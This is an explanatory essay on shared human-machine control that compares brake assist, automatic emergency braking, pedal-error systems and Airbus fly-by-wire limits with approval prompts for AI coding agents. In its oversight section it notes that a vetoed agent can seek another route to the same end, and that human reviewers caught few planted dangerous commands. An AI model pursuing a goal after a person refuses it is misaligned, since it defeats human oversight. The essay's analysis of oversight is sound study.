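# Human intent as trigger, AI as amplifier: shared control from brake assist to AI agents

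## How a person and a machine divide one action

In shared control, a person and a machine both shape the same action. Power wheelchairs, surgical tools, cars, drones and video games use it, and engineers have worked on it since the 1960s. In many of these designs, the person gives a very short input, such as a press, a click or a nudge on a stick, and the machine determines how strongly, when and by what steps to act on it. AI systems that write code or operate a browser have brought the same division of labour to software.

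When a driver stamps on the brake pedal in a car with brake assist, the driver decides that the car should stop, and when, while the system controls much of the braking. The Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 89/00)* (2017), which reprints the United Nations rules for these systems, defines brake assist as a function that "deduces" an emergency from how the driver presses the pedal, chiefly how hard in some cars and how fast in others. The system then helps the driver reach the hardest braking the car can achieve, even if the driver pressed with only part of the force that such a stop would otherwise need.

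Another example is a programmer who clicks "approve" on a command proposed by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. Its language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as a file editor, and give the details needed to run it. The surrounding software checks each request, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. In the agent toolkit from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each call passes through a series of checks. Any of them can decide whether the call runs or pass the decision to the developer's own code, which may ask a person.

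An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse an agent's next action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, long required approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. The programmer says yes or no after the model has already chosen the command, the files it touches and the reason for taking that step now.

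The press and the click are both triggers: human signals that start, release or permit an action. The amplifier is the part of the machine that decides how large the response is and how to carry it out. Gain is the size of the response relative to the size of the human input:

gain = size of the machine's response ÷ size of the human input

A brake's gain is deceleration divided by pedal force. Drivers learn the gain of an ordinary brake, but brake assist changes it in the middle of a press. Once a force-sensing system has detected an emergency, the UN rules require a significant rise in the ratio of deceleration (or brake pressure) to pedal force. A click on "approve" is different because pressing harder has no effect. The same click can release a command that lists a folder or one that deletes it, so all the variation in the response comes from the machine.

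### Where shared control begins and ends

Under manual control, the person shapes the whole action and the machine only transmits it, while under full automation the machine acts without any human signal. Between these is automation that a person only watches, which is easy to confuse with a trigger design because both involve a person. For example, automatic emergency braking on buses and trucks warns the driver and then brakes by itself. Under UN rules published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, the driver can override it at any time by a conscious action such as steering or flooring the accelerator. The driver can stop this braking, but the system starts it. Brake assist, in contrast, acts only when the driver presses the brake pedal.

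People are also bad at supervising automation. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on drivers in this role and reports drivers who were bored or distracted, trusted the automation too much, and were slow to take back manual control in critical moments.

Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) proposed a strict definition in which human and robot must act together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes warning systems, which never act; traded control, where person and machine take turns; and some stability systems, which make corrections too fast for any human. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020)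 reads the same definition as excluding anti-lock brakes and what it calls the "human-says-robot-does" approach.

Under that strict definition, the approve click is not shared control, and brake assist is at best a borderline case. The wider definition, in which both parties shape one action, covers both and lets us compare them. But Abbink and his co-authors have a good reason for the strict definition. They want each party to perceive directly how the other is altering its intent, without waiting for the outcome. A driver can feel the steering wheel push back immediately, while someone who approves a command learns what the machine did with the approval only when the results arrive, if at all.

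### From undersea robots to a map of designs

The modern history starts with remote manipulators. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced supervisory control, in which a person sets intermediate goals and a machine with limited autonomy reaches them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, took up the problem for vehicles and arms working under water, and drew the line that later writers still use: to share control, person and computer are active at the same time; to trade it, they alternate. (The terms slip easily. Wang and colleagues print the two definitions the wrong way round.)

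SUPERMAN, a manipulator system developed at MIT in the same years, already had the whole trigger pattern. The operator first taught the arm a routine for unscrewing a nut, in which it gripped the nut, turned it, pulled, and checked the resistance. If the resistance stayed above a set level, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. After that, the operator could press one button to have the arm remove a nut and drop it in a box. The operator chose which nut to remove and when, and the computer determined how many turns were needed. The operator could also halt all action with a stop button or take direct manual control by pulling the control stick.

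Sheridan and Verplank's report became famous for a scale of ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated and extended. In paraphrase it runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
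4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

An approval prompt matches the description of level 5 almost word for word. Brake assist does not fit clearly at any one level, because the driver starts braking unprompted, as at level 1, but the computer raises the pressure without asking, as at level 7. The scale uses one number to cover several different jobs. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, executing it), each with its own level. They also warned that automation "does not merely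 supplant but changes human activity", so the person left to approve actions has a new job rather than just less of the old one.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber studied intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, whereas earlier designs had given each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. In shared control, the fourth level of their ten-level taxonomy, the person and the computer both generate options, the person picks one, and the two carry it out together.

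The most useful later classification replaces the ladder with four independent axes, which Cimolino and Graham (2022) call a dimension space. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, they compared 55 systems from games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids, remote robots and surgery, and placed each on all four axes.

- AI role describes who does which task. The machine may support the person throughout, take over tasks the person hands it, do work that the person can take back, allow both kinds of transfer, or hold tasks of its own that the person never performs.
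- Supervision records who corrects whom: the person the machine, the machine the person, each the other, or neither.
- Influence records whether either party adjusts its commands in response to the other's.
- Mediation is the rule for producing one command out of two, either by combining them or by selecting one.

Combination often means a weighted sum. In the notation of Wang and colleagues,

u_s = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

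where u_h is the human's command, u_c the controller's, u_s the command the vehicle receives, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the person drives alone and at λ = 0 the machine does. The weight is a different quantity from gain: λ settles whose command counts for more, and gain settles how much comes out for a given push.

The formula suits a person and a machine turning the same steering wheel. It fits a trigger poorly, because a trigger contributes timing and permission but little or no magnitude. Cimolino and Graham's corpus contains a clear example, a one-button version of the arcade game *Frogger*. The player presses the button when the character should move and the software picks the direction, a division that no value of λ describes.

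In Cimolino and Graham's catalogue of 55 systems, the machine supervises the person in 23 and the person supervises the machine in nine, contrary to the usual picture of a human overseer. Six systems have supervision in both directions, and 17 have none. All nine mobility aids are among the 23 where the machine corrects the person. Cimolino and Graham require tight coupling through a common interface, which excludes an agent that works alone between approvals, but their questions about who corrects whom easily apply to such an agent too.

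### Four questions to ask of any design

Designs as different as a brake pedal and a permission box can be compared by asking what information the person's signal gives the machine, who sets the size of the response, how long the signal stays valid, and whether the person can withdraw it in time.

The force and speed of a pedal press both vary with the driver's alarm, so a press carries more information than a click, which carries one bit. The less information a signal carries, the more the machine has to infer. If it infers wrongly, it may act on an intent the person did not have (a false activation) or fail to act on one the person did have (a missed activation). Designers of smart wheelchairs deliberately rely on heavy inference because they expect the user's joystick commands to contain errors. Many of their systems interpret the commands, and some override a command that would cause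 a collision.

The person, the machine, or a contest between them can determine the size of the response. Marcano and colleagues describe how a car's hardware can settle that contest. If a mechanical linkage joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, a driver who pushes hard enough overrides the automation, but if only a wire connects them, the automation can have final authority however hard the driver pushes. Surgical robots filter out a surgeon's tremor and may resist a cut, but in Cimolino and Graham's survey they never force the surgeon to make a movement. With an approval prompt, the model sets the size before the person sees anything, and the person can accept or refuse it.

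Signals also differ in how long they last. Pressure on a brake pedal is a continuous signal that ends when the driver lifts their foot, but an approval in software can outlast the situation that prompted it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, permission to modify files lasts until the session ends, while some prompts offer only a one-time approval. Designers also have to plan for missing signals. One DJI drone in Cimolino and Graham's corpus flies back to a set location after three seconds without a signal from its pilot.

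Withdrawal depends on the pace of the action as much as on the presence of a stop button. An override is a human input that cancels or outweighs what the machine is doing, and it only helps if there is enough time to use it. Abbink and colleagues give the example of a brain-controlled wheelchair, which has to announce a chosen turn early enough for the user to overrule it. A command that deletes a directory may finish before the person who approved it has reread the line.

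### Why the last click is not enough

As a working test, oversight is meaningful when the person has the information, time and power to change the outcome, and does so when it matters. An engineer can check whether the design provides information, time and power before anyone uses the machine, but has to observe it in use to learn whether people actually change outcomes. Philosophers and lawyers add further conditions about reasons and responsibility.

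These ingredients don't always occur together in practice. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on managing the risks of agents, lists interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as separate principles. This makes sense because a person may be able to stop an agent but not read its plan, or the reverse.

An approval prompt only partly passes the test, even though nothing happens until a human agrees. It shows the text of a command but not the files and servers on which the consequences depend. Users can take as long as they like to decide, though the work stops while they read. They can veto a proposal, but the agent remains free to look for another way to reach the same end. Their approval also covers only the actions that trigger a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a tiered system in which some types of tool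 need approval and others do not.

A high approval rate by itself proves little about whether a person's review has any effect, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. A better measure is how many of the rare dangerous commands the person stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. If automatic approval would have let through the same actions, the person's review had no effect, even though the person made the final click.

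Feeling in control is also poor evidence of how the action was divided. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that helps people catch a falling ruler by stimulating their forearm muscles. It can close the hand faster than any human can react, but users may not feel that they made the catch if the hand closes before they notice the ruler falling. The designers therefore delayed the stimulation enough to preserve the user's sense of agency, while keeping the catch faster than the user could manage unaided.

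The driver with brake assist is in nearly the opposite position to the programmer. The driver never has final control over brake pressure and may not know that the system exists. But the driver can see the road, can release the pedal, and has caused a stop that would not otherwise have happened. As long as the car has interpreted the pedal press correctly, the driver's signal determines the outcome, even though the machine supplied much of the force.

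## Brake assist: reading an emergency from a pedal

Drivers in an emergency often press the brake too softly, particularly at the start of the stop, so their cars slow less than the brakes and tyres would allow. Brake assist is meant to make up the difference. Dodd and Knight (2007), of the UK's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), reviewed these systems for the European Commission in *Technical Assistance and Economic Analysis in the Field of Legislation*. At the time, carmakers offered them as an unregulated option on some models.

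Brake assist recognizes an emergency by how fast the driver starts to press the pedal. In 1998, as Dodd and Knight recount, Toyota engineers found that the pedal starts moving at a significantly different speed in an emergency than in normal braking. That starting speed was the same whether or not the driver went on to press hard enough for full braking, so the first moments of even a weak press can show that the driver wants to stop as fast as possible. In one car that other researchers tested in 2001, the vast majority of emergency presses were faster than 300 mm/s and most ordinary presses were slower. The two groups overlapped, though, and designers have to set a threshold somewhere in the overlap.

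### From the pedal to full braking

An electronic system typically works as follows:

1. The driver presses the pedal, and sensors measure the pressure in the brake lines. The pressure stands in for the force of the foot, and its rate of rise for the speed of the pedal.
2. The controller compares these values with stored thresholds, which often vary with the car's speed. One system in Dodd and Knight's review needs a much faster press when the car is barely moving, which makes activation less likely during parking.
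3. If the press qualifies, a pump or powered booster raises the brake pressure above the level that the foot alone would produce.
4. The pressure climbs until the wheels are about to lock. The anti-lock braking system (ABS) then rapidly releases and reapplies the brakes, which keeps the tyres gripping.
5. The driver lifts the foot, and the extra braking ends.

Some simpler designs use a two-stage piston inside the brake booster instead of a controller. The piston gives more help once the foot pushes past a certain force.

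Brake assist can help a car reach its maximum deceleration sooner and stay there, but it can't raise that maximum, which ABS and tyre grip determine.

The last step lets the driver end a false activation. During TRL tests of braking in a bend, one driver pressed the pedal quickly but with far less force than full braking needed. The car's assist, which was triggered by pedal speed, braked hard, and the driver aborted the run by releasing the pedal.

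### Force, speed or several criteria

*Proposal for Supplement 9 to Regulation No. 13-H* (2009), from the UN commission that hosts international vehicle rules (UNECE), defines three categories of brake assist. Category A detects an emergency from pedal force and category B from pedal speed. Category C uses several criteria, which must include how fast the driver presses the pedal. The UN has since given brake assist in passenger cars its own regulation, No. 139.

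Once activated, a force-triggered system only increases the braking produced by a given pedal force, so the driver can still choose a moderate stop. Speed-triggered and multi-criteria systems must instead raise brake pressure until the car brakes as hard as it can.

For force-triggered systems, the rule starts from the point where assistance begins. The maker declares a threshold force F_T and the deceleration a_T that the car reaches at that force, which must lie between 3.5 and 5.0 m/s². A straight line from zero through that point estimates the force that the driver would need for full ABS deceleration, a_ABS, if the gain never changed:

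F_extrapolated = F_T × a_ABS / a_T

Brake assist must then cut the additional force, meaning the force beyond F_T, by between 40 and 80 per cent.

Suppose F_T is 60 N, a_T is 4 m/s² and a_ABS is 10 m/s². The extrapolated force is 60 × 10 / 4 = 150 N, which is 90 N above the threshold. Cutting that 90 N by 40 to 80 per cent leaves between 18 and 54 N, so full braking must occur at a pedal force between 78 and 114 N. Above the threshold, each extra newton must therefore produce between 1.7 and 5 times as much deceleration as it did below.

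Earlier drafts of the rule set only the 40 per cent minimum, and Dodd and Knight argued for an upper bound as well. Without one, a maker could legally build a car that jumped to full braking as soon as the pedal force passed the threshold. In the example, a driver pressing with 60 N would get 4 m/s² and a driver pressing with 61 N would get 10 m/s². They thought this could have "serious adverse safety effects". They expected that existing rules on graduated braking would probably block such a design, but wanted to remove any doubt. They admitted that their 80 per cent limit had no experimental basis and put it in square brackets for further analysis or negotiation, and the UN text kept the figure.

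The rules allow systems triggered by pedal speed to jump to full braking. A driver who squeezes the pedal gradually could pass a force threshold in ordinary braking, but would have to stamp on the pedal to pass a speed threshold.

The test for these systems requires a car to brake harder than the driver's current pressure on the pedal would normally make it. At 100 km/h, a test driver stamps on the pedal as the maker specifies. After 0.8 seconds, the driver eases off to between 50 and 70 per cent of the force normally needed for full braking. The car must still average at least 85 per cent of its full ABS deceleration until it slows to 15 km/h. The first moments of the press therefore determine how hard the car brakes throughout the stop, as long as the driver's foot stays on the pedal.

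Makers didn't always describe their triggers correctly. TRL tested three cars on a track. One maker had listed its system as force-triggered, but the engineers found no sign of brake assist in that car. Deceleration rose in a nearly straight line with force until ABS took over, and discussions with the maker produced no firm explanation. Another maker had described its system as speed-triggered, but a fast press activated it only when the initial force was also high. The maker later agreed that the system used several criteria.

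### The TRL simulator trial

TRL also tested the designs on ordinary drivers in a simulator. It recruited 36 people, two of whom dropped out with simulator sickness. The other 34 each drove the same rural route three times, once without assistance, once with force-triggered assistance and once with speed-triggered assistance, in varying order. Each drive contained five emergencies, in which a pedestrian stepped out from the left or right, a car pulled out from either side, or the car ahead made an emergency stop.

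The results below come from Dodd and Knight, except for the braking distances, which are calculated as v²/2a, where a is their mean deceleration and v is 22.2 m/s (80 km/h).

| Set-up | Stops analysed | Mean deceleration (m/s²) | Time to 90% of peak (s) | Braking distance from 80 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assist | 33 | 7.54 | 0.93 | 32.7 |
| Force-triggered | 54 | 7.89 | 0.79 | 31.3 |
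| Speed-triggered | 49 | 8.88 | 0.60 | 27.8 |

All three differences in mean deceleration were statistically significant. The speed-triggered car stops 4.9 metres sooner than the unassisted car, which is still moving at about 31 km/h at that point. The distances leave out the driver's reaction time, which adds 22 metres for every second. They are also based on constant deceleration, which slightly understates the unassisted car's stopping distance because its braking builds up slowly while it is moving fastest.

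The trial has serious weaknesses. Thirty-four drivers with 15 emergencies each should have produced 510 stops, but TRL analysed only 136. It discarded some runs because the simulator had reverted to a different brake setting, and neither TRL nor the software's supplier could explain why. It also kept only the stops in which the driver was 40 to 60 metres from the hazard when it appeared and reacted between 0.5 and 2 seconds later. Some drivers had begun to expect trouble and braked before anything happened. The simulator also could not reproduce the feeling of deceleration, so nobody felt the car respond to the pedal.

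The force-triggered set-up also had a fault. TRL had programmed a 40 per cent cut in additional pedal force, the legal minimum, but the simulator delivered only 18 per cent. A real car with that system would have failed the proposed test. Dodd and Knight estimated that a working version would have reached about 8.1 m/s², giving a braking distance of 30.5 metres, between the two assisted results. They drew a line through only three points to get this figure, and one point came from the speed-triggered system, so the estimate is rough at best. The trial is good evidence that boosting a quick press shortens a stop, but it doesn't show which trigger is better.

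### Where to put the threshold

A low threshold catches more of the drivers who press timidly, but it also catches drivers who brake briskly for a traffic light. Raising it avoids those false activations but causes missed ones, and in the extreme the system helps only people who were already braking hard. A missed activation leaves the driver with an ordinary brake, while a false one causes a sudden hard stop that the driver behind has no reason to expect.

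Four carmakers gave TRL data on 14 systems. Two were triggered by pedal force, six by pedal speed and six by multiple criteria. The pedal-speed thresholds ranged from 90 to 620 mm/s, although the makers may not all have measured at the same point on the pedal. According to the industry, drivers and passengers had complained that some simple speed-triggered systems activated when nobody intended an emergency stop. Makers responded by adding conditions on force and vehicle speed, which reduced unwanted activations but meant the driver had to do more to trigger the assist.

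The European Commission's draft would have required carmakers to set brake assist's trigger threshold within a permitted range of pedal speeds. ACEA, the carmakers' association, objected that the right threshold depends on how the pedal feels. If one car's pedal travels further than another's for the same force, the same frightened driver will move it faster. TRL's data supported the objection. When the laboratory replaced the car in its simulator, the best threshold moved from between 0.6 and 1.0 full pedal strokes per second to about 1.3. A narrow range would therefore have forced some carmakers to use bad thresholds, and one wide enough to suit every car would not have constrained any of them.

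So the regulators let makers define the trigger for speed-triggered and multi-criteria systems. Under the UNECE text, the maker declares what kind of press activates the system and demonstrates that it does. Dodd and Knight had also recommended that makers provide evidence that their triggers work for ordinary drivers. The 2009 text does not require this, so a system can pass even if few drivers ever press the pedal in the declared way.

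In its simulator trial, TRL set the trigger at 1.3 strokes per second because just over 90 per cent of ordinary presses were slower than that. Nearly one in ten ordinary presses would therefore still activate brake assist. This hardly mattered in a trial full of staged emergencies, but it would be intolerable in a car whose driver brakes dozens of times on a single trip.

### Drivers who never reach the trigger

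Fitch, Blanco and colleagues (2010) tested two production cars for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Human Performance Evaluation of Light Vehicle Brake Assist Systems*. Sixty-four people drove either a Mercedes-Benz R350 or a Volvo S80 along a closed track at 45 mph (72 km/h) until an inflatable barricade unexpectedly blocked the road. Eleven stopped for it, but none of the 64 activated brake assist.

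When the drivers met the barricade again, this time expecting it, three activated brake assist. The experimenters then showed everyone how to make a hard stop, after which 18 drivers (28 per cent) activated the system at least once during repeated braking. For the 13 drivers whose stops could be compared directly, stops were on average 1.43 feet (44 cm) shorter with brake assist, a difference that was not statistically significant.

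Tests with a mechanical pedal-pusher help explain the small gain. When the machine pressed the Mercedes pedal just hard enough to approach the trigger, brake assist cut the stopping distance by 20.2 feet (6.2 metres). When the machine pressed as hard as it could, the saving fell to 0.1 feet. Brake assist therefore helps only within a narrow range of pedal force, because a gentler press doesn't activate it and a driver who presses with full force doesn't need it. The 18 drivers had just learned to press hard when they activated it, so the comparison probably underestimates the benefit to someone who presses fast but weakly. That underestimate doesn't account for the result at the surprise barricade, where the benefit was zero because nobody activated the system.

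Fitch and colleagues also found that drivers could not tell when brake assist had activated, which means they cannot learn to trigger it better. The drivers still said they liked it and would buy a car that had it.

Dodd and Knight had similarly warned that their trial may have slightly overstated the benefit of real systems. The speed trigger in their simulator responded as soon as the pedal moved fast enough, but many production systems also need the driver to keep the pedal moving that fast until the force builds.

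### Evidence from real crashes

In 2005 Page, Foret-Bruno and Cuny compared a small group of cars that had brake assist with similar cars that did not. According to Dodd and Knight, the equipped cars had about 11 per cent fewer accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Page and his colleagues also predicted that brake assist would prevent 10 to 12 per cent of pedestrian deaths, assuming that it halves the time a car takes to reach maximum deceleration. In the TRL simulator that time fell by only about a third, and that figure was partly extrapolated from the faulty force-triggered system. Dodd and Knight scaled the prediction down to between 6.6 and 8.6 per cent. These forecasts depend heavily on how many frightened drivers brake in a way that triggers the system, and the American track tests give reason for doubt.

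Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, followed 1,021 Cadillacs that had both automatic emergency braking and a driver-triggered system that boosted panic braking. Over a year and nearly 12 million miles, one or both systems activated about once every 10,000 miles, and 44 per cent of the cars never had an activation. Automatic braking alone made up 78 per cent of activations and driver-triggered support alone 21 per cent.

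Among activations that began above 10 mph and lasted at least 0.16 seconds, driver-triggered support alone accounted for 52 per cent of the speed the cars lost, automatic braking alone for 28 per cent, and just ten events in which both acted for 19 per cent. Automatic braking accounted for more of the change in closing speed towards the vehicle ahead, at 48 per cent compared with 41 per cent for driver-triggered support. So the human trigger still mattered a great deal in cars that could brake without it. However, these figures show how much speed the cars lost while each system was active, and some of that loss came from the driver's own braking.

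To study crashes, Flannagan and colleagues used a larger set of the same models. Cars with the two systems had 17 per cent fewer crashes severe enough to send an automatic crash notification, but the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from the driver-triggered system.

### Braking without a trigger

Automatic emergency braking is for drivers who never touch the pedal. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also targets crashes in which drivers brake too weakly. It requires automatic braking for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h.

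The rule tests cars both with and without driver braking. With a stationary car ahead, the test car must avoid a collision without any driver input at speeds up to 80 km/h. Other runs, at 70 to 100 km/h, include a press on the brake pedal about one second after the collision warning. Above 80 km/h, the tests therefore measure how well the car adds to the driver's braking.

Without a pedal press, the car has to infer from the scene ahead that it needs to brake, and the driver may have a different plan. In comments on the proposed rule, Hyundai, Mitsubishi and Porsche warned that the rule could cause false alarms and even avoidable collisions, Automotive Dive reported. Porsche pointed out that drivers at high speed usually prefer to steer around an obstacle, and that the system has to brake before they would have begun to steer. At that moment the car has no information about whether the driver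 means to steer, so a driver who has already chosen a gap would experience the braking as a false activation. Porsche recommended that above 62 mph the car should warn the driver and then strengthen the driver's own braking, which would make the pedal press the trigger again. The rule as issued still requires automatic braking at those speeds.

It limits false activation. In a test with a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, any deceleration the car adds to manual braking must stay below 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²). Makers may not give ordinary drivers a general off switch for automatic braking, although it may turn off in certain modes, such as towing.

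The rule's timetable is uncertain. In April, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a government freeze had created uncertainty for carmakers. The regulation still gives major makers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA said current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and asked for data on false-positive braking.

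Nearly all new light vehicles in the United States already have automatic braking under a voluntary pledge by 20 manufacturers, but the pledge sets a much lower standard. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do much better.

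### When the press is a mistake

A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may press harder as the car speeds up. A bus driver who fully presses the accelerator to override automatic braking makes the same movement with the opposite intent. Because pedal movement alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, newer systems also use sensors that detect objects in front of and behind the car. These systems suppress acceleration if the press would drive the car into something, whereas brake assist amplifies the effect of the driver's press.

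The errors have different consequences here too. A missed activation lets the car lurch into a wall or a person, while a false one holds back a driver who wants to move, perhaps out of the path of another vehicle. If no further press of the pedal can override the suppression, it amounts to a hard limit on the driver.

UN Regulation No. 175 sets rules for this technology as Acceleration Control for Pedal Error. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than drivers of other generations to press the wrong pedal. The regulation entered into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

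*UN Regulation No. 175*, an entry in the online vehicle-rules register GlobalAutoRegs, lists an April 2025 proposal for a first series of amendments to the regulation. It also records that industry associations submitted a scenario for a driving-simulator experiment in March 2026, as part of research towards a global technical regulation, and that a further amendment proposal followed in May. China has gone further for electric and other "new-energy" passenger vehicles. Its revised safety standard, GB 7258-2026, calls for them to suppress acceleration after a mistaken press of the accelerator and takes effect on 1 July 2027, as the Chinese outlet 直播海南 reported in *新能源、智驾新版强制性国标发布* (2026).

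## Fly-by-wire: turning a pilot's command into a limited manoeuvre

Software that suppresses a mistaken press of the accelerator rarely intervenes, but in most modern airliners software shapes every command the pilot gives, from take-off to landing. In these fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical signals to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire into wide use with the A320 in 1988. A control law is the rule that links a movement of the stick to the aircraft's response.

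### From the stick to the control surfaces

Airbus pilots fly with a sidestick, a short handle beside the seat. In an older aircraft, pulling back on the controls moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down. In a fly-by-wire Airbus, pulling back on the sidestick commands a load factor, which is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight. The load factor is 1 (or 1 g) in level flight, and at 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy as usual.

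The law for pitch combines load factor with the rate at which the nose is turning, in a quantity named C* ("C star"). Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, write it as

C* = n + (V/g) × q

where n is the load factor at the pilot's seat, V the airspeed, g the acceleration of gravity and q the pitch rate. Both terms matter because a pull rotates the nose first and bends the flight path a moment later. In their simulation of an aircraft much like the A320, a pull on the stick works as follows:

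1. The computer converts the stick's position into a demand for C*, and from that into a demand for load factor.
2. If the demand exceeds a limit, the computer cuts it back to the limit.
3. The computer calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, that would produce the remaining load factor: α = nW / (½ρV²S × C_Lα). Here W is weight, ρ air density, S wing area, and C_Lα the rate at which the wing's lift coefficient grows with the angle.
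4. It converts that angle into a pitch rate and moves the elevators until the aircraft's measured motion matches.

Because speed is squared in step 3, an aircraft flying twice as fast needs only a quarter of the angle of attack for the same load factor. The pilot makes the same pull at both speeds, and the computer works out the different elevator movements. The gain, measured as load factor per degree of stick, therefore stays steady. With a fixed linkage from stick to elevator, it would increase with speed.

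The pilot commands a roll rate by moving the stick sideways. When the pilot centres the stick, the computer holds the bank angle the aircraft has reached. The pilot's signal is therefore continuous, with a direction and a size, and it ends when the pilot lets go.

### The limits in numbers

Envelope protection is flight control software that keeps an aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load. Lombaerts and colleagues give these limits for Airbus aircraft in normal law, the everyday mode of the flight controls:

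| Quantity | Limit | What happens near it |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g with flaps and landing gear retracted | The computer cuts back any larger demand |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 30° nose-up | The computer stops the nose at the limit |
| Bank | 67° either way | Beyond 33°, stick position sets the bank angle itself instead of a roll rate |
| Angle of attack | A maximum that varies with flap setting and speed | Beyond a lower threshold, stick position sets the angle of attack itself |
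| Speed | Near the maximum operating speed | The computer raises the nose, and the pilot cannot override it |

The bank and load limits are consistent. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which reaches 2.5 at about 66°, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit.

Angle of attack needs the most elaborate protection. If the angle grows too large, the airflow separates, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Airbus software therefore makes the stick control the angle of attack directly beyond a threshold called alpha-protection. Releasing the stick then commands the threshold angle, and holding it fully back commands the maximum, alpha-max, which is below the stall angle. A frightened pilot can pull as hard as possible without having to judge where the stall begins. In July 2012 an Air France A321 approaching Paris lost speed without the crew noticing,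 and this protection activated. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records no damage.

The protections remain after any single system failure, according to Airbus, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. The aircraft then switches to alternate law, which keeps the load limit but not the bank and angle-of-attack protections, or to direct law, which has no protections.

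### Hard limits against soft limits

Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which resist the pilot but can be overridden. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes how the 777 sounds warnings and makes the controls heavier as the pilot nears a limit. A pilot who keeps pulling can go beyond 2.5 g. Boeing's later 787 also combines fly-by-wire with envelope protection.

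Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot and an official of the Air Line Pilots Association, argued for soft limits in Evans's column. Designers build in a 50 per cent safety margin, so a structure rated for 2.5 g should survive about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain would be sensible to risk damaging the aircraft. Rogers wanted a button on the Airbus sidestick that would allow another half g with each press. Supporters of his view pointed to a China Airlines 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, and the force tore off large parts of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco.

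John Lauber, who headed an Airbus safety office, replied that hard limits should keep an aircraft out of such a dive. In the 747, the autopilot had struggled to hold altitude and heading while the speed decayed. He said an Airbus A340 in the same position would have given up altitude to keep its speed. He also argued that pilots reach the best available performance faster when they can pull the stick to its stop without hesitating, which saves height when the ground is close. Most airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers. He doubted that anyone could write a sound procedure for using Rogers's button.

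Part of this dispute depends on airspeed. The lift a wing can produce before it stalls grows with the square of airspeed, so the highest load factor it can reach is (V/V_s)², where V_s is the stall speed in level flight. Below about 1.6 times the stall speed, the wing stalls before it reaches 2.5 g, so a pilot would gain nothing by overriding the load limit. This supports Lauber's warning that an extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one. Reaching 3.8 g takes almost twice the stall speed. Rogers's button would help in a fast dive towards terrain, but not in a slow approach that had gone wrong.

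The 747 incident is weak evidence for either side. It shows that an airframe can survive 5 g, but not that the crew needed more than 2.5 g to recover. Lauber's account of what an A340 would have done is a prediction from the aircraft's manufacturer.

Accident statistics don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer either. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal accidents from loss of control in flight are 91 per cent less frequent per flight in "generation 4" airliners, which have fly-by-wire and envelope protection, than in generation 3, which introduced electronic cockpit displays and flight management computers. By the end of 2025, generation 4 airliners had made more than 293 million flights, with no fatal accident of this kind in the preceding decade. But Airbus counts the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among aircraft with envelope protection, so the figure combines both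 kinds of limit.

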